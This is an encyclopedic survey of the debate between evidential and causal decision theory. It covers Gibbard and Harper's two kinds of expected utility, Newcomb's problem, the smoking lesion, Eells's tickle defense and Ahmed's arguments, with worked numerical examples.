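# Gibbard and Harper's two kinds of expected utility and the debate over evidential decision theory

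## Gibbard and Harper's two kinds of expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Its central rule is to pick an act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper pointed out that this is really two rules, because an agent could use either of two sets of probabilities. If she weights each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act, the average is V, the act's news value, which measures how glad she should be to learn that she will perform it. If she weights each outcome by the probability that it would result if she performed the act, the average is U, the act's efficacy value, which measures how well the act would bring about what she wants.

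Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose an act with the highest V. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose an act with the highest U, or the highest score on a later causal formula that serves the same purpose. V and U rank the options alike in most everyday choices, and the debate is about cases where their rankings differ.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* first circulated as a discussion paper at Northwestern University (Gibbard and Harper 1976). The final text appeared in a conference volume in 1978 and was reprinted in the anthology *Ifs* (Gibbard and Harper 1981). The 1976 draft reportedly lacks Death in Damascus, a case in the published paper that later became important to critics of CDT.

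### Weighting outcomes by conditional probability

Melissa Fusco gives an example in her chapter of *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* (2022), a collection on Gibbard's work. Calliope can bet a dollar, at even odds, that Otto will win his tennis match. Otto gains confidence when he sees her betting on him, so his chance of winning is 70% if she bets and 40% if she doesn't. Calliope rarely bets, and thinks it only 20% likely that she will today. Her overall probability that Otto wins is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46. If she uses that number to evaluate the bet, she expects to lose eight cents (0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08) and turns it down.

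That is obviously wrong. The figure of 0.46 comes mostly from situations in which she doesn't bet, and those have no bearing on what the bet is worth. She needs the conditional probability of a win given that she bets, which is the probability that she bets and Otto wins, divided by the probability that she bets. It is 0.7, and the bet is worth 0.7 − 0.3, a gain of forty cents. Richard Jeffrey built a general theory on this idea in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). If S stands for each possible outcome of an act A, and D(S) for how desirable that outcome is, then

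V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × D(S)

Conditional probabilities also rule out a misuse of dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act that does better in every state, provided the states do not depend on the act. In one of Gibbard and Harper's examples, King David wants Bathsheba, another man's wife, but fears that taking her would provoke a revolt. He might reason that he should take her because he would rather have her whether or not there is a revolt. Dominance does not support this reasoning, because whether there is a revolt depends on what he does.

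But "depend" can mean either that the act is evidence about the state or that it influences the state. In his reply to the contributors to *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Gibbard recalls that he and Harper showed how much this distinction matters. The ordinary expected utility calculation gives V if an agent divides the possibilities into states that are evidentially independent of her acts, and U if she divides them into states that her acts do not influence.

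### Stalnaker's letter and King Solomon

The idea behind U came out of an exchange about the logic of "if". David Lewis had proved that no conditional statement can have a probability that always matches the corresponding conditional probability. Stalnaker (1980), in his *Letter to David Lewis*, written on 21 May 1972, suggested that the probabilities of conditionals were still good for something, namely deliberation. Gibbard and Harper took up the suggestion. They wrote A □→ S for the counterfactual "if I were to do A, S would be the case", and defined

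U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(S)

Stalnaker preferred these weights because he thought an agent who deliberates is comparing what will happen if she does one thing with what would happen if she did another. An act can be evidence for a good state of affairs without helping to bring it about. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for the act, since the agent would be changing the evidence while knowing that she isn't changing the facts.

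Harper had witnessed the exchange with Lewis and described it to Gibbard, who was staying at Harper's house for a conference in 1975. They talked into the evening and produced a draft. Gibbard wrote in 2022 that they had buried Stalnaker's credit too deep in a footnote and had regretted it ever since.

Gibbard and Harper illustrate the gap between V and U with a variation on David's predicament. King Solomon also wants another man's wife, but he has learned from works of psychology and political science that some kings have charisma and others lack it, and that a king's upbringing and genes fix this before adulthood. Kings without charisma tend to act unjustly. They also tend to lose their thrones, but because of their ignoble bearing rather than their unjust acts. Solomon doesn't know which kind of king he is. Sending for the woman would be unjust, so it would be evidence that he lacks charisma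 and that a revolt is coming. Abstaining therefore has the higher V, if he cares enough about his throne. Yet his chance of facing a revolt would be the same whichever he did, so sending for her has the higher U. Gibbard and Harper think he should clearly go by U, because if he abstains, he gives up something he wants in order to receive good news about a matter he cannot change. The smoking lesion, the most discussed case in this literature, has the same structure.

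### Newcomb's problem

The sharpest conflict comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. She knows that a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that one, and has left it empty if it predicted she would take both.

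In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst (2013) supposes that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 have desirabilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.99, so V is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. Given that she takes both, that probability is 0.01, so V is 0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.91.

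To calculate U, let p be her probability that the million is in the box. The predictor has already acted, so the contents of the box would be the same whichever choice she made, and p is the right weight for both acts.

| | Million in the box | Box empty | V | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 100 | 0 | 99 | 100p |
| Take both boxes | 101 | 10 | 10.91 | 10 + 91p |

Taking both boxes has a higher U than taking one, by 10 − 9p, which is at least 1 for every possible p. Dominance applies again, but this time the act does not influence the states. With these desirabilities, an agent who maximizes V takes one box even if the predictor is only about 53% accurate.

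The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that people who do so mostly leave with $1,000, while those who take one box mostly leave with $1 million. Gibbard and Harper accepted this but denied that it shows taking both boxes to be irrational. They argued that the predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally, and that irrational people will do well if the predictor is good at identifying them. An agent who finds the opaque box empty would not have received the million by leaving the $1,000 behind.

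Causal decision theorists can accept part of the opposing view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise on which, before the predictor makes its prediction, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is still irrational at the time of choice. Stalnaker, who favoured taking both, added in his letter that anyone who does so should then bet that the million isn't there. Maximizers of U and V agree about what the act is evidence for but disagree about whether that is a reason to perform it. The argument over who ends up richer returned in Arif Ahmed's work.

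### What the counterfactuals have to be like

Gibbard and Harper's calculation of U depends on two assumptions about counterfactuals. The first is modus ponens: if A and A □→ S are both true, then S is true. The second is conditional excluded middle: for any A and S, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. The second assumption makes the weights in U add up to one. Without it, there could be an act for which nothing definite would have happened, and the sum would leave out some of the agent's probability.

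Lewis thought that chance produces such acts. If nobody flips a fair coin, it seems arbitrary to say that it would have landed heads, and just as arbitrary to say that it would have landed tails. But if neither is true, the formula can give badly wrong values. Gallow (2024), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The buyer will lose $99 or $100. If "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both certainly false, each gets probability zero, so the U of buying is zero and buying looks no worse than declining.

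Lewis called the objection decisive against conditional excluded middle, but he kept CDT and changed what its counterfactuals are about. It may be indeterminate how the coin would land, but it is determinate that it would have a 50% chance of landing heads. So the agent should calculate A's expected utility under each hypothesis about what the chances would be if she did A, then average the results, weighted by how probable she finds each hypothesis. The agent then correctly calculates an expected loss of $99.50 for the bet. The correction doesn't change what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem, and Gibbard and Harper had themselves expressed reservations about conditional excluded middle.

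### Do counterfactuals track causes?

Counterfactuals may not give the causal answer at all. In Newcomb's problem, U favours both boxes only if the contents of the opaque box would have been the same whichever choice the agent made. The philosophers Daniel Hunter and Reed Richter disputed Gibbard and Harper's handling of these counterfactuals as early as 1978. English permits another reading, which philosophers call backtracking because one reasons from a supposed change in the present to a difference in the past. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone who insists on eight hours of sleep and can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. An agent who backtracks in Newcomb's problem will think that if she took both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. Terence Horgan argued in 1981 that on this reading Gibbard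 and Harper's own formula favours one box, as *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) notes.

Dorst reaches the same result without relying on loose English. On the usual account, A □→ S is true if S holds in the possible situations most like the actual one in which A is true. Dorst argues that it makes sense to be confident in the predictor only if one thinks it is also right in nearly all the nearby possible situations. But then, in the nearest situation where the agent takes both boxes, the predictor predicted that she would. If the predictor is right in all nearby situations, U is 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both.

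Dorst supports this with a case without a predictor. Suppose that today is someone's only chance to visit the zoo. If she goes, then a year ago she was one year away from going to the zoo, and if she stays at home, she wasn't. That fact about last year depends counterfactually on her choice, but her choice did not cause it. Dorst concludes that defenders of CDT should either accept that Gibbard and Harper's version is much closer to EDT than it looks, or stop using counterfactuals to define CDT.

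The zoo case is easier to answer than the predictor case. "A year away from going" is just another description of today's visit, and Lewis's version requires states that describe occurrences distinct from the choice. For the predictor case, *Two-boxing is irrational* says that Gibbard and Harper can simply stipulate the reading they need, which holds the past fixed. On that reading, the nearest situation in which the agent does the unexpected thing is one in which the predictor made a rare mistake. This seems right, and it saves the formula. But if the reading is stipulated, the formula makes the causal view precise without giving a reason to hold it. Someone who takes one box can accept every number in the calculation and still ask why this counterfactual, rather than the backtracking one, should guide choice.

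Another technical worry is that the scores can depend on how a state is worded. *An argument against some causal decision theories*, a 2009 blog post, describes a man who wants a walk only if it is dry. It is pouring, and he will very probably stay in. He redescribes "it isn't raining" as "either it isn't raining, or I walk if and only if I don't actually walk". The added clause can never be true, so the two descriptions are logically equivalent. But they can differ inside a counterfactual, where "actually" still refers to the real situation, in which he probably stays in. With the post's numbers, a walk in the rain scores at least 3 and staying in scores at most 1. The example is contrived, and banning such descriptions would block it, but a theorist who wants a fully general formula would have to justify the ban.

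Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that, because counterfactuals and causes don't always match, a decision theory based on counterfactuals is different from CDT. He thinks it is also better, since what matters is whether things would go well if one chose an option, not whether the option would cause them to go well. Gallow replies that CDT has always been based on counterfactuals. He finds a counterfactual theory in all the founding texts, by Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Brian Skyrms, Howard Sobel and James Joyce. Skyrms preferred to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals and wrote his formula in terms of factors outside the agent's influence, but he accepted a counterfactual version of it. On Gallow's account, the founders differed over how to interpret the counterfactuals and how much is determinate about what would happen.

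Gibbard's later view fits Gallow's history and agrees with Hedden's point about the word "causal". In *Meaning, Decision, and Norms* he puts "causal" in scare quotes and says he would rather call U instrumental expected utility. If someone were to nod, she would be indicating agreement, but the nod would not cause the indicating. If she cares about whether she indicates agreement, the calculation should include it.

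### The collapse of U into V

The third section of the 1978 paper contains a short result that attracted little notice for decades. It concerns the probability an agent gives to A □→ S on the supposition that she does A. By the definition of conditional probability, and then by the two assumptions about counterfactuals,

P(A □→ S given A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A)

= P(S and A) / P(A)

= P(S given A)

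The step from the first line to the second holds because A □→ S and S have the same truth value when A is true. If A □→ S is true, S follows by modus ponens. If A □→ S is false, A □→ not-S is true by conditional excluded middle, and not-S follows by modus ponens.

The last line is the weight that appears in V. So an agent maximizes V if she evaluates each act with the probabilities she would have after learning that she had performed it, even if she uses counterfactuals throughout her formula.

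This matters because of an objection Andy Egan raised in 2007. He agreed with Gibbard and Harper about Newcomb's problem but thought CDT failed in a case he called the Murder Lesion. In it, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. A hit would be very good for her and a miss very bad. She has practised and believes she would hit. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them both more likely to attempt murder and bound to shoot badly.

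In his chapter of *Meaning, Decision, and Norms*, Harper reports the numbers from Joyce's version of the case, in which Alfred is a despot. One person in five has the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss, while 10% of those without it shoot and all of them hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Before she decides, Mary's probability of having the lesion is 0.2, so the U of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and under CDT it seems she should shoot. But two in three people who shoot have the lesion, so once she has resolved to shoot, she should expect to miss.

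Egan argued that CDT makes an agent rely on her initial opinions about what her acts would cause, when she ought to use the opinions she will have once she acts. With that change, the score for shooting becomes ⅔ × (−30) + ⅓ × 10, or about −16.7, and Mary does not shoot. Fusco points out in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2017) that, by the 1978 result, this revised score is V. In Newcomb's problem it is 99 for taking one box and 10.91 for taking two, so Egan cannot use it and also keep the two-boxing verdict he shared with Gibbard and Harper. Switching to Lewis's formula does not help, because Fusco proves the same collapse for counterfactuals about chances.

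Her result also raises a difficulty for CDT. Rationality ordinarily requires agents to revise their probabilities in light of what they learn, and agents who act learn that they have acted. If they can foresee how their opinions will change, defenders of CDT have to explain why they shouldn't use the better-informed opinions now.

Joyce answers that Mary should use some of that information. As she becomes inclined to shoot, she should raise her probability that she has the lesion and calculate again, much as a blackjack player should look at her hole card before asking for another. The process settles when that probability reaches 0.25, where shooting has an expected utility of 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0. This is the same as not shooting, so CDT permits either. Many people still feel that shooting is irrational. Harper suspects that this reaction comes partly from moral qualms about killing,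 which is plausible for this case but doesn't explain why the two options should have equal expected utility.

Gibbard gives a more direct answer in his reply to Fusco and Harper. He states what he calls the proper comparability dictum, which requires an agent comparing two acts to evaluate both with the same probabilities. Egan's proposal violates the dictum because it evaluates shooting with the opinions of someone who shoots and not shooting with the opinions of someone who doesn't. Gibbard thinks this is also the central mistake in EDT. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who obeys the dictum takes both boxes whether she uses her prior probabilities, those she would have after taking both, or those she would have after taking one. A defender of EDT will reply that different acts really do give her different evidence, and that the dictum just forbids her to use it. Gibbard acknowledges that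 some people find EDT reasonable and so reject the dictum.

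## The smoking lesion and Eells's tickle defense

Susan enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get lung cancer far more often than other people, but also that smoking is harmless. Smoking and cancer go together only because some people have a lesion that tends to cause both. Almost everyone who has written about the case thinks Susan should smoke, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees. Yet abstaining would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, so it seems to have the higher V. That makes the case more awkward for EDT than Newcomb's problem, where many people would take one box.

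Philosophers call such cases medical Newcomb problems. In each, a common cause produces both an illness and a tendency to act in some way, but the act does not contribute to the illness. Nozick included one in his 1969 paper, about a person deciding whether to go to graduate school when a single gene causes both a taste for academic life and a terrible disease in middle age. The smoking version began as a real hypothesis from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a shared genetic cause might explain why smokers get cancer. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on causal decision theory, still called the case "Fisher's smoking gene problem". Stalnaker's 1972 letter to Lewis describes a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic tendency to cancer goes with a nervous disposition that inclines people to smoke. Writers usually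 trace the lesion itself to Brian Skyrms's work of 1980. Fisher was wrong about smoking, so readers have to set the real facts aside when they consider the case.

Suppose that smoking is worth 1,000 to Susan and that cancer would cost her 1,000,000. Cancer strikes 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The probability that Susan has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Her probability of cancer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 if she smokes and 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206 if she abstains, so

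V(smoke) = 1,000 − 0.794 × 1,000,000 = −793,000

V(abstain) = −0.206 × 1,000,000 = −206,000

V is much higher for abstaining than for smoking. In calculating U, the probability of cancer is the same for both acts, so the possibility of cancer lowers U equally for both, and U is 1,000 higher for smoking.

### Eells's argument

The philosopher Ellery Eells replied on behalf of EDT in 1981, and at greater length in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. He argued that the calculation of V above leaves out what Susan knows about her own beliefs and desires. If she is rational, the lesion can lead her to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look like the best choice, and she can find out what she believes and wants before she acts.

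The argument relies on screening off. One fact screens off another when someone who knows the first gets no further evidence from the second about the matter at hand. For example, someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about tomorrow's weather from a barometer. In the simplest version of Eells's defense, the lesion causes a craving, or "tickle", and Susan notices it. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

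Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument in probabilities. Let A be the act of smoking, L the presence of the lesion, and T a full description of Susan's beliefs and desires. If the lesion affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires, then

P(A given T and L) = P(A given T and not-L)

Susan knows her own beliefs and desires, so T has probability 1 for her and drops out:

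P(A given L) = P(A given not-L)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so it follows that

P(L given A) = P(L given not-A)

Smoking is therefore no evidence of the lesion. Only the lesion connects smoking with cancer, so smoking is no evidence of cancer either. This last step assumes that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. Eells and Elliott Sober later defended EDT without that assumption in *Common causes and decision theory*.

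Suppose Susan notices a craving, and this raises her probability of having the lesion to 0.8.

| What Susan knows | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statistics | 0.8 | 0.2 | −793,000 | −206,000 |
| That she has the craving | 0.8 | 0.8 | −793,000 | −794,000 |

V is now 1,000 higher for smoking than for abstaining, just as U is. Susan already received the bad news when she noticed the craving, and abstaining doesn't change it.

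The screening off has to be nearly complete, though. Each percentage point by which smoking raises the probability of the lesion lowers the V of smoking by 9,800, while the pleasure of smoking adds only 1,000. Abstaining will have the higher V if smoking raises that probability by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. A vague sense of having a craving may not screen off enough of the correlation to keep the increase that small.

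### Why Eells takes both boxes

Most defenders of EDT think one should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Eells thought one should take both, and that maximizing V leads to that choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the box. Once she has checked her finger, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money, and taking both boxes has the higher V.

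Real agents have no such finger, but Eells thought that their knowledge of their own beliefs and desires always serves as a substitute, which became known as a metatickle. Something about the agent must have allowed the predictor to foresee her choice. If it works through her beliefs and desires, and she knows them, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The million is equally likely to be there whether she takes one box or both, so taking both is worth $1,000 more.

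Eells therefore wanted EDT to reach the same verdicts as CDT without putting causation into the formula for expected utility. An agent still needs causal beliefs, such as the belief that the lesion works through desire, but they affect the calculation by shaping her conditional probabilities. If he was right, both CDT and any argument for EDT that appeals to the wealth of people who take one box are unnecessary.

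### Agents who don't know their own motives

David Lewis accepted in 1981 that the defense works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be unable to tell how strong her desires are until she acts, and then her act is evidence about them. Stalnaker had anticipated the problem in 1972, when he stipulated that, if the genetic hypothesis is true, the man in his example has no independent way of finding out whether he has the nervous disposition.

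Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since it requires an agent to assign probabilities to every relevant hypothesis about what causes what. If we're comparing the two theories as guides, we should compare their best versions. An agent can't be guided by a formula unless she has access to the numbers in it.

That is a fair answer if following EDT means calculating V. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out that it need not. EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest V, given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without knowing what those beliefs and desires are. In the post's revised smoking lesion case, a gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene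 have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it, and she cares far more about avoiding cancer than about smoking. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would give her the excellent news that she lacks it, and EDT tells her to abstain.

The post expresses some doubt that the case is coherent, because it requires a strange kind of ignorance: the agent can't tell whether she would accept cancer for the sake of a cigarette. If she calculated V, she would have to write down how bad cancer is for her, which would reveal that she lacks the gene. But an agent who acts on her desires without inspecting them could be in this position, and Eells's argument gives her no reason to smoke.

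Bas van Fraassen suggested a related objection, that the common cause might produce slips, affecting whether an agent carries out her choice rather than what she chooses. Knowing her motives would then not screen off the act, because slips don't come from her motives. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, reports Eells and Sober's answer that a rational agent should regard the direction of her slips as random with respect to the outcome, and to the extent that she doesn't, her problem isn't one for decision theory. Armendt objects that slips can be skewed without making deliberation pointless. Ahmed replies more simply that if the gene can interfere between intention and act, Susan really chooses whether to try to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try.

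### Deliberation over time

Paul Horwich raised a different doubt, that an agent may know exactly what she believes and wants and still not know how these lead her to act. For instance, she may doubt that she always maximizes expected utility. Her choice would then be evidence about how her mind works, and so perhaps about what the predictor detected in it.

Eells answered in 1984 with an account of deliberation. Like Mary in Joyce's treatment of the Murder Lesion, the agent keeps treating her current inclination as evidence and recalculating until nothing changes, but Eells's agent calculates V. By then she has observed which act her motives are leading her to choose, and she doesn't need a theory of how they influence her. Jeffrey had made a similar proposal in 1981, in which an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities she has at the end of deliberation.

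The process may not end where Eells wanted. Skyrms modelled it for Newcomb's problem, assuming that the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises when V favours taking both and falls when V favours taking one. He also assumed that the closer she is to certain of either choice, the less evidence her choice gives her about whether the million is there, and that at certainty it gives her none.

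Suppose she begins undecided. One-boxing is still strong evidence of the million, so she leans towards one box. As she becomes surer of taking one box, the evidence weakens. Eventually the million is only 0.1 percentage points more likely given one box than given both. That difference is worth $1,000, the same as the amount in the transparent box, so the two acts have equal V and she stops. If she became any surer of taking one box, taking both would look better and she would become less sure again. She ends up almost certain that she will take one box. At that point maximizing V permits either choice, while CDT permits only taking both. An agent ends up certain of taking both only if she starts out strongly inclined to do so.

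Eells tried to restart the agent's stalled deliberation by adding a sense of urgency, which makes her dislike indecision as the time to act approaches. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's probabilities or desirabilities, so Eells had in effect invented a new decision theory.

Huttegger's solution drops Skyrms's second assumption. In Skyrms's model, the evidence weakens only as the agent becomes certain of a choice. Huttegger lets it weaken for as long as she deliberates, even if she is far from a decision. Deliberation then no longer stops when the two acts have equal V, because the agent is still learning about herself. The evidence weakens further, and taking both boxes comes to have the higher V. She may lean towards one box for a while, but Huttegger shows that, if nothing else affects her deliberation, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes from nearly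 any starting point.

This answers Skyrms, but the model assumes that reflection will remove the correlation between the act and the money, and Huttegger acknowledges that it may not. An agent can reasonably believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking. Her choice will then remain evidence about the million however long she deliberates, and if that evidence is strong enough, V will favour taking one box. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't act with "integrity", because she thinks that something other than her beliefs, her desires and her decision rule influences her choice. This belief may be uncomfortable, but it isn't irrational, and an agent facing a very good predictor might have excellent grounds for it.

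The method also has trouble outside Newcomb's problem. Khan applies it to a version of Death in Damascus, in which a woman must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, which carries a small penalty, and Death is probably waiting in whichever city she chooses. Some causal decision theorists think she should use a chance device that makes her flee slightly less than half the time. Khan finds that Huttegger's agent doesn't reliably reach that answer. The result depends on exactly how the evidence fades, which made no difference in Newcomb's problem.

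### The right act for the wrong reason

Howard Sobel was willing to grant that deliberation removes the misleading evidence, but he argued in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) that deliberation still would not always lead to the right act. Eells denied that one of Sobel's counterexamples, the Popcorn Problem, was genuine. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), Sobel maintained that ideal maximizers of V would still choose differently from ideal maximizers of U in some problems where neither act dominates.

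He added that they would hope for different things even when they had no choice to make. Suppose a friend wants Susan to be healthy and, less urgently, to enjoy herself. The friend can't feel Susan's craving, so news that Susan had given up smoking would be welcome, and by the standard of V the friend should hope for it. But giving up would do Susan no good. The tickle defense doesn't work here because it depends on knowledge that only Susan has.

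Sobel concluded that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reason. Neal similarly wonders whether people approve of Susan's smoking because they reason causally without noticing it, and whether the tickle defense is an attempt to remove causation from that reasoning afterwards. A follower of Eells can reply that a theory of choice only has to get choices right, and that there is nothing wrong with the friend being glad to hear good news. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one theory could explain both what we should do and what we should want, which Sobel thought ought to fit together.

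### Could the lesion change how people decide?

Ahmed uses the tickle defense differently from Eells. He defends EDT and does not follow Eells in taking both boxes. He wants to show that medical cases are not counterexamples to EDT, because EDT and CDT agree about what Susan should do once she can feel her craving. He remarks that a case in which she can feel it isn't a real smoking lesion problem.

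He also has a version, reconstructed in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, that doesn't require Susan to know all her desires. Suppose Susan knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. Then abstaining would show her only that bad news moves her, and nothing about the gene. So smoking would not be worse news, which contradicts the assumption. The post answers with its revised case, where the agent doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news, because she doesn't know which desires she has.

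Both versions require the lesion to influence smoking through desire. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both EDT and CDT, stipulates that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking. But the lesion might instead affect which decision rule people follow. Perhaps everyone wants to smoke, and people with the lesion tend to become causal decision theorists.

Ahmed calls this absurd. If the lesion causes smoking, it must do so even among people who have never heard of it. Smoking isn't evidence of anything for them, so EDT and CDT give them the same advice, and a lesion that changed only their decision rule wouldn't affect how much they smoked. Eells rejected the idea because he thought that whatever makes a person rational, such as her training, would overwhelm any influence of the lesion on her choice of rule.

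Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everyone has heard of the lesion. People once believed, mistakenly, that smoking and cancer were correlated, though not because smoking caused cancer. They all wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and some didn't. Researchers later found that a correlation really had appeared. Randomly assigning people to smoke or not made no difference to cancer rates, and researchers learned from interviews that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The best remaining explanation is that the lesion affects how people decide. The story is far-fetched, as Neal admits, but not much more so than the original. Against Eells, Neal argues that thoughtful people have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so at least some of them must be using the wrong rule while trying to be rational.

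Ahmed's position is also hard to reconcile with his work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, as Neal notes, he argues that a common cause could undermine the tickle defense by affecting how people deliberate.

In Neal's story, Susan has no craving that would reveal the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal thinks she should still smoke. He compares her case to one in which people who make sensible decisions get cancer more often than people who make foolish ones. If you noticed this pattern, you would hardly expect to protect yourself by deciding foolishly. Neal also points out that EDT would apparently recommend that Susan pay to be tested for the lesion, although she would smoke whatever the result.

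A defender of EDT could reply that Susan can also know her own decision rule. If she is certain that she follows EDT, she can already infer from that whatever she could learn about the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence that she has it. This reply works for an agent who has settled on a decision theory, but not for one who is still torn between the two theories, because her choice may be the first sign of which one she accepts.

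*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) clarifies where the lesion has to act. Its model is a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its causes and a random term. Besides the lesion, smoking, cancer and utility, the model has variables for the decision theory a person follows and for that person's picture of the world. These last two determine whether someone who follows EDT or CDT smokes. If the lesion affects neither of them, it can influence smoking only among people who follow some other theory or none. The model can also let the lesion affect a person's picture of the world, which is close to Eells's hypothesis, or their decision theory, which is Neal's hypothesis.

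Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should want everyone to follow in order to raise average utility. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if people correctly estimate the quantities their theory uses and the theory affects their utility only through what they do. With the numbers used above, everyone would smoke if they all followed CDT and abstain if they all followed EDT. Just as many people would get cancer either way, but under CDT everyone would gain 1,000 from smoking.

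Sjölander's EDT agents compare how smokers and nonsmokers fare on average, and they ignore anything they know about themselves. The proof therefore counts against EDT without the tickle defense, a version Eells had already given up. The proof also doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, where the second assumption fails if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows. In that case, following EDT can itself cause the predictor to put the million in the box.

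## Ahmed's case for evidential decision theory and the replies

Eells defended EDT by arguing that it gives the same advice as CDT. Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, argues that where their advice differs, EDT's is better. His thesis is that only what an act is evidence for matters to choice, whether or not the act causes it. The book begins by calling causality "a pointless superstition", but Ahmed defends only the claim that it is pointless. He grants that there are causes and effects, and asks what use an agent has for knowing about them.

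Ahmed answers by going through situations in which causal knowledge seems to make a practical difference. In some, such as the smoking lesion, he argues that EDT and CDT agree, so the causal knowledge doesn't affect what the agent should do. In others they disagree, and he argues that following CDT is worse, often by describing a bet on which its followers lose money. If he is right about all of them, an agent can ignore causation and use EDT, the simpler theory.

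Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favours CDT, discussed the book chapter by chapter on his blog in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He accepts that EDT is conceptually simpler, but thinks Ahmed exaggerates how much harder CDT is to apply. Ahmed starts from preferences that rank propositions by their news value. If he had started from preferences about how good it would be for each proposition to be true, CDT would have been the easier theory to state. Schwarz also denies that CDT needs any special metaphysics of causation, since an agent can consider what would happen if she chose each option. Most of the book's argument therefore depends on its cases.

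### Betting on the Past

Newcomb's problem requires an extraordinary predictor. Ahmed instead used determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens, including what people choose. He had already done this in *Causal Decision Theory Is False* (2010), which describes a case where CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

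In the book's version, Alice is confident that determinism is true and that she can still choose freely. She must take one of two bets on the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Take Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Alice can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so it has the higher U. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. So V is −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2. Ahmed thinks she clearly should take Bet 2.

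Weirich (2015), in a review of the book, gives the standard causal reply. Alice loses $1 on Bet 1, but since P is false, she would have lost $10 on Bet 2. The case resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already takes both boxes.

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that CDT doesn't recommend Bet 1 in this version. The past can't have caused Alice to take Bet 2 unless she takes it, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1, and CDT agrees with Ahmed that she should take Bet 2. The same is true if the person offering the bets settles them by watching what she does. In Ahmed's more careful version, P describes only the distant past, which leads to Alice's choice only given a particular set of laws. CDT may well recommend Bet 1 there, but Schwarz leans towards Bet 1 himself. He suspects that readers who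 prefer Bet 2 are still thinking of the loose version.

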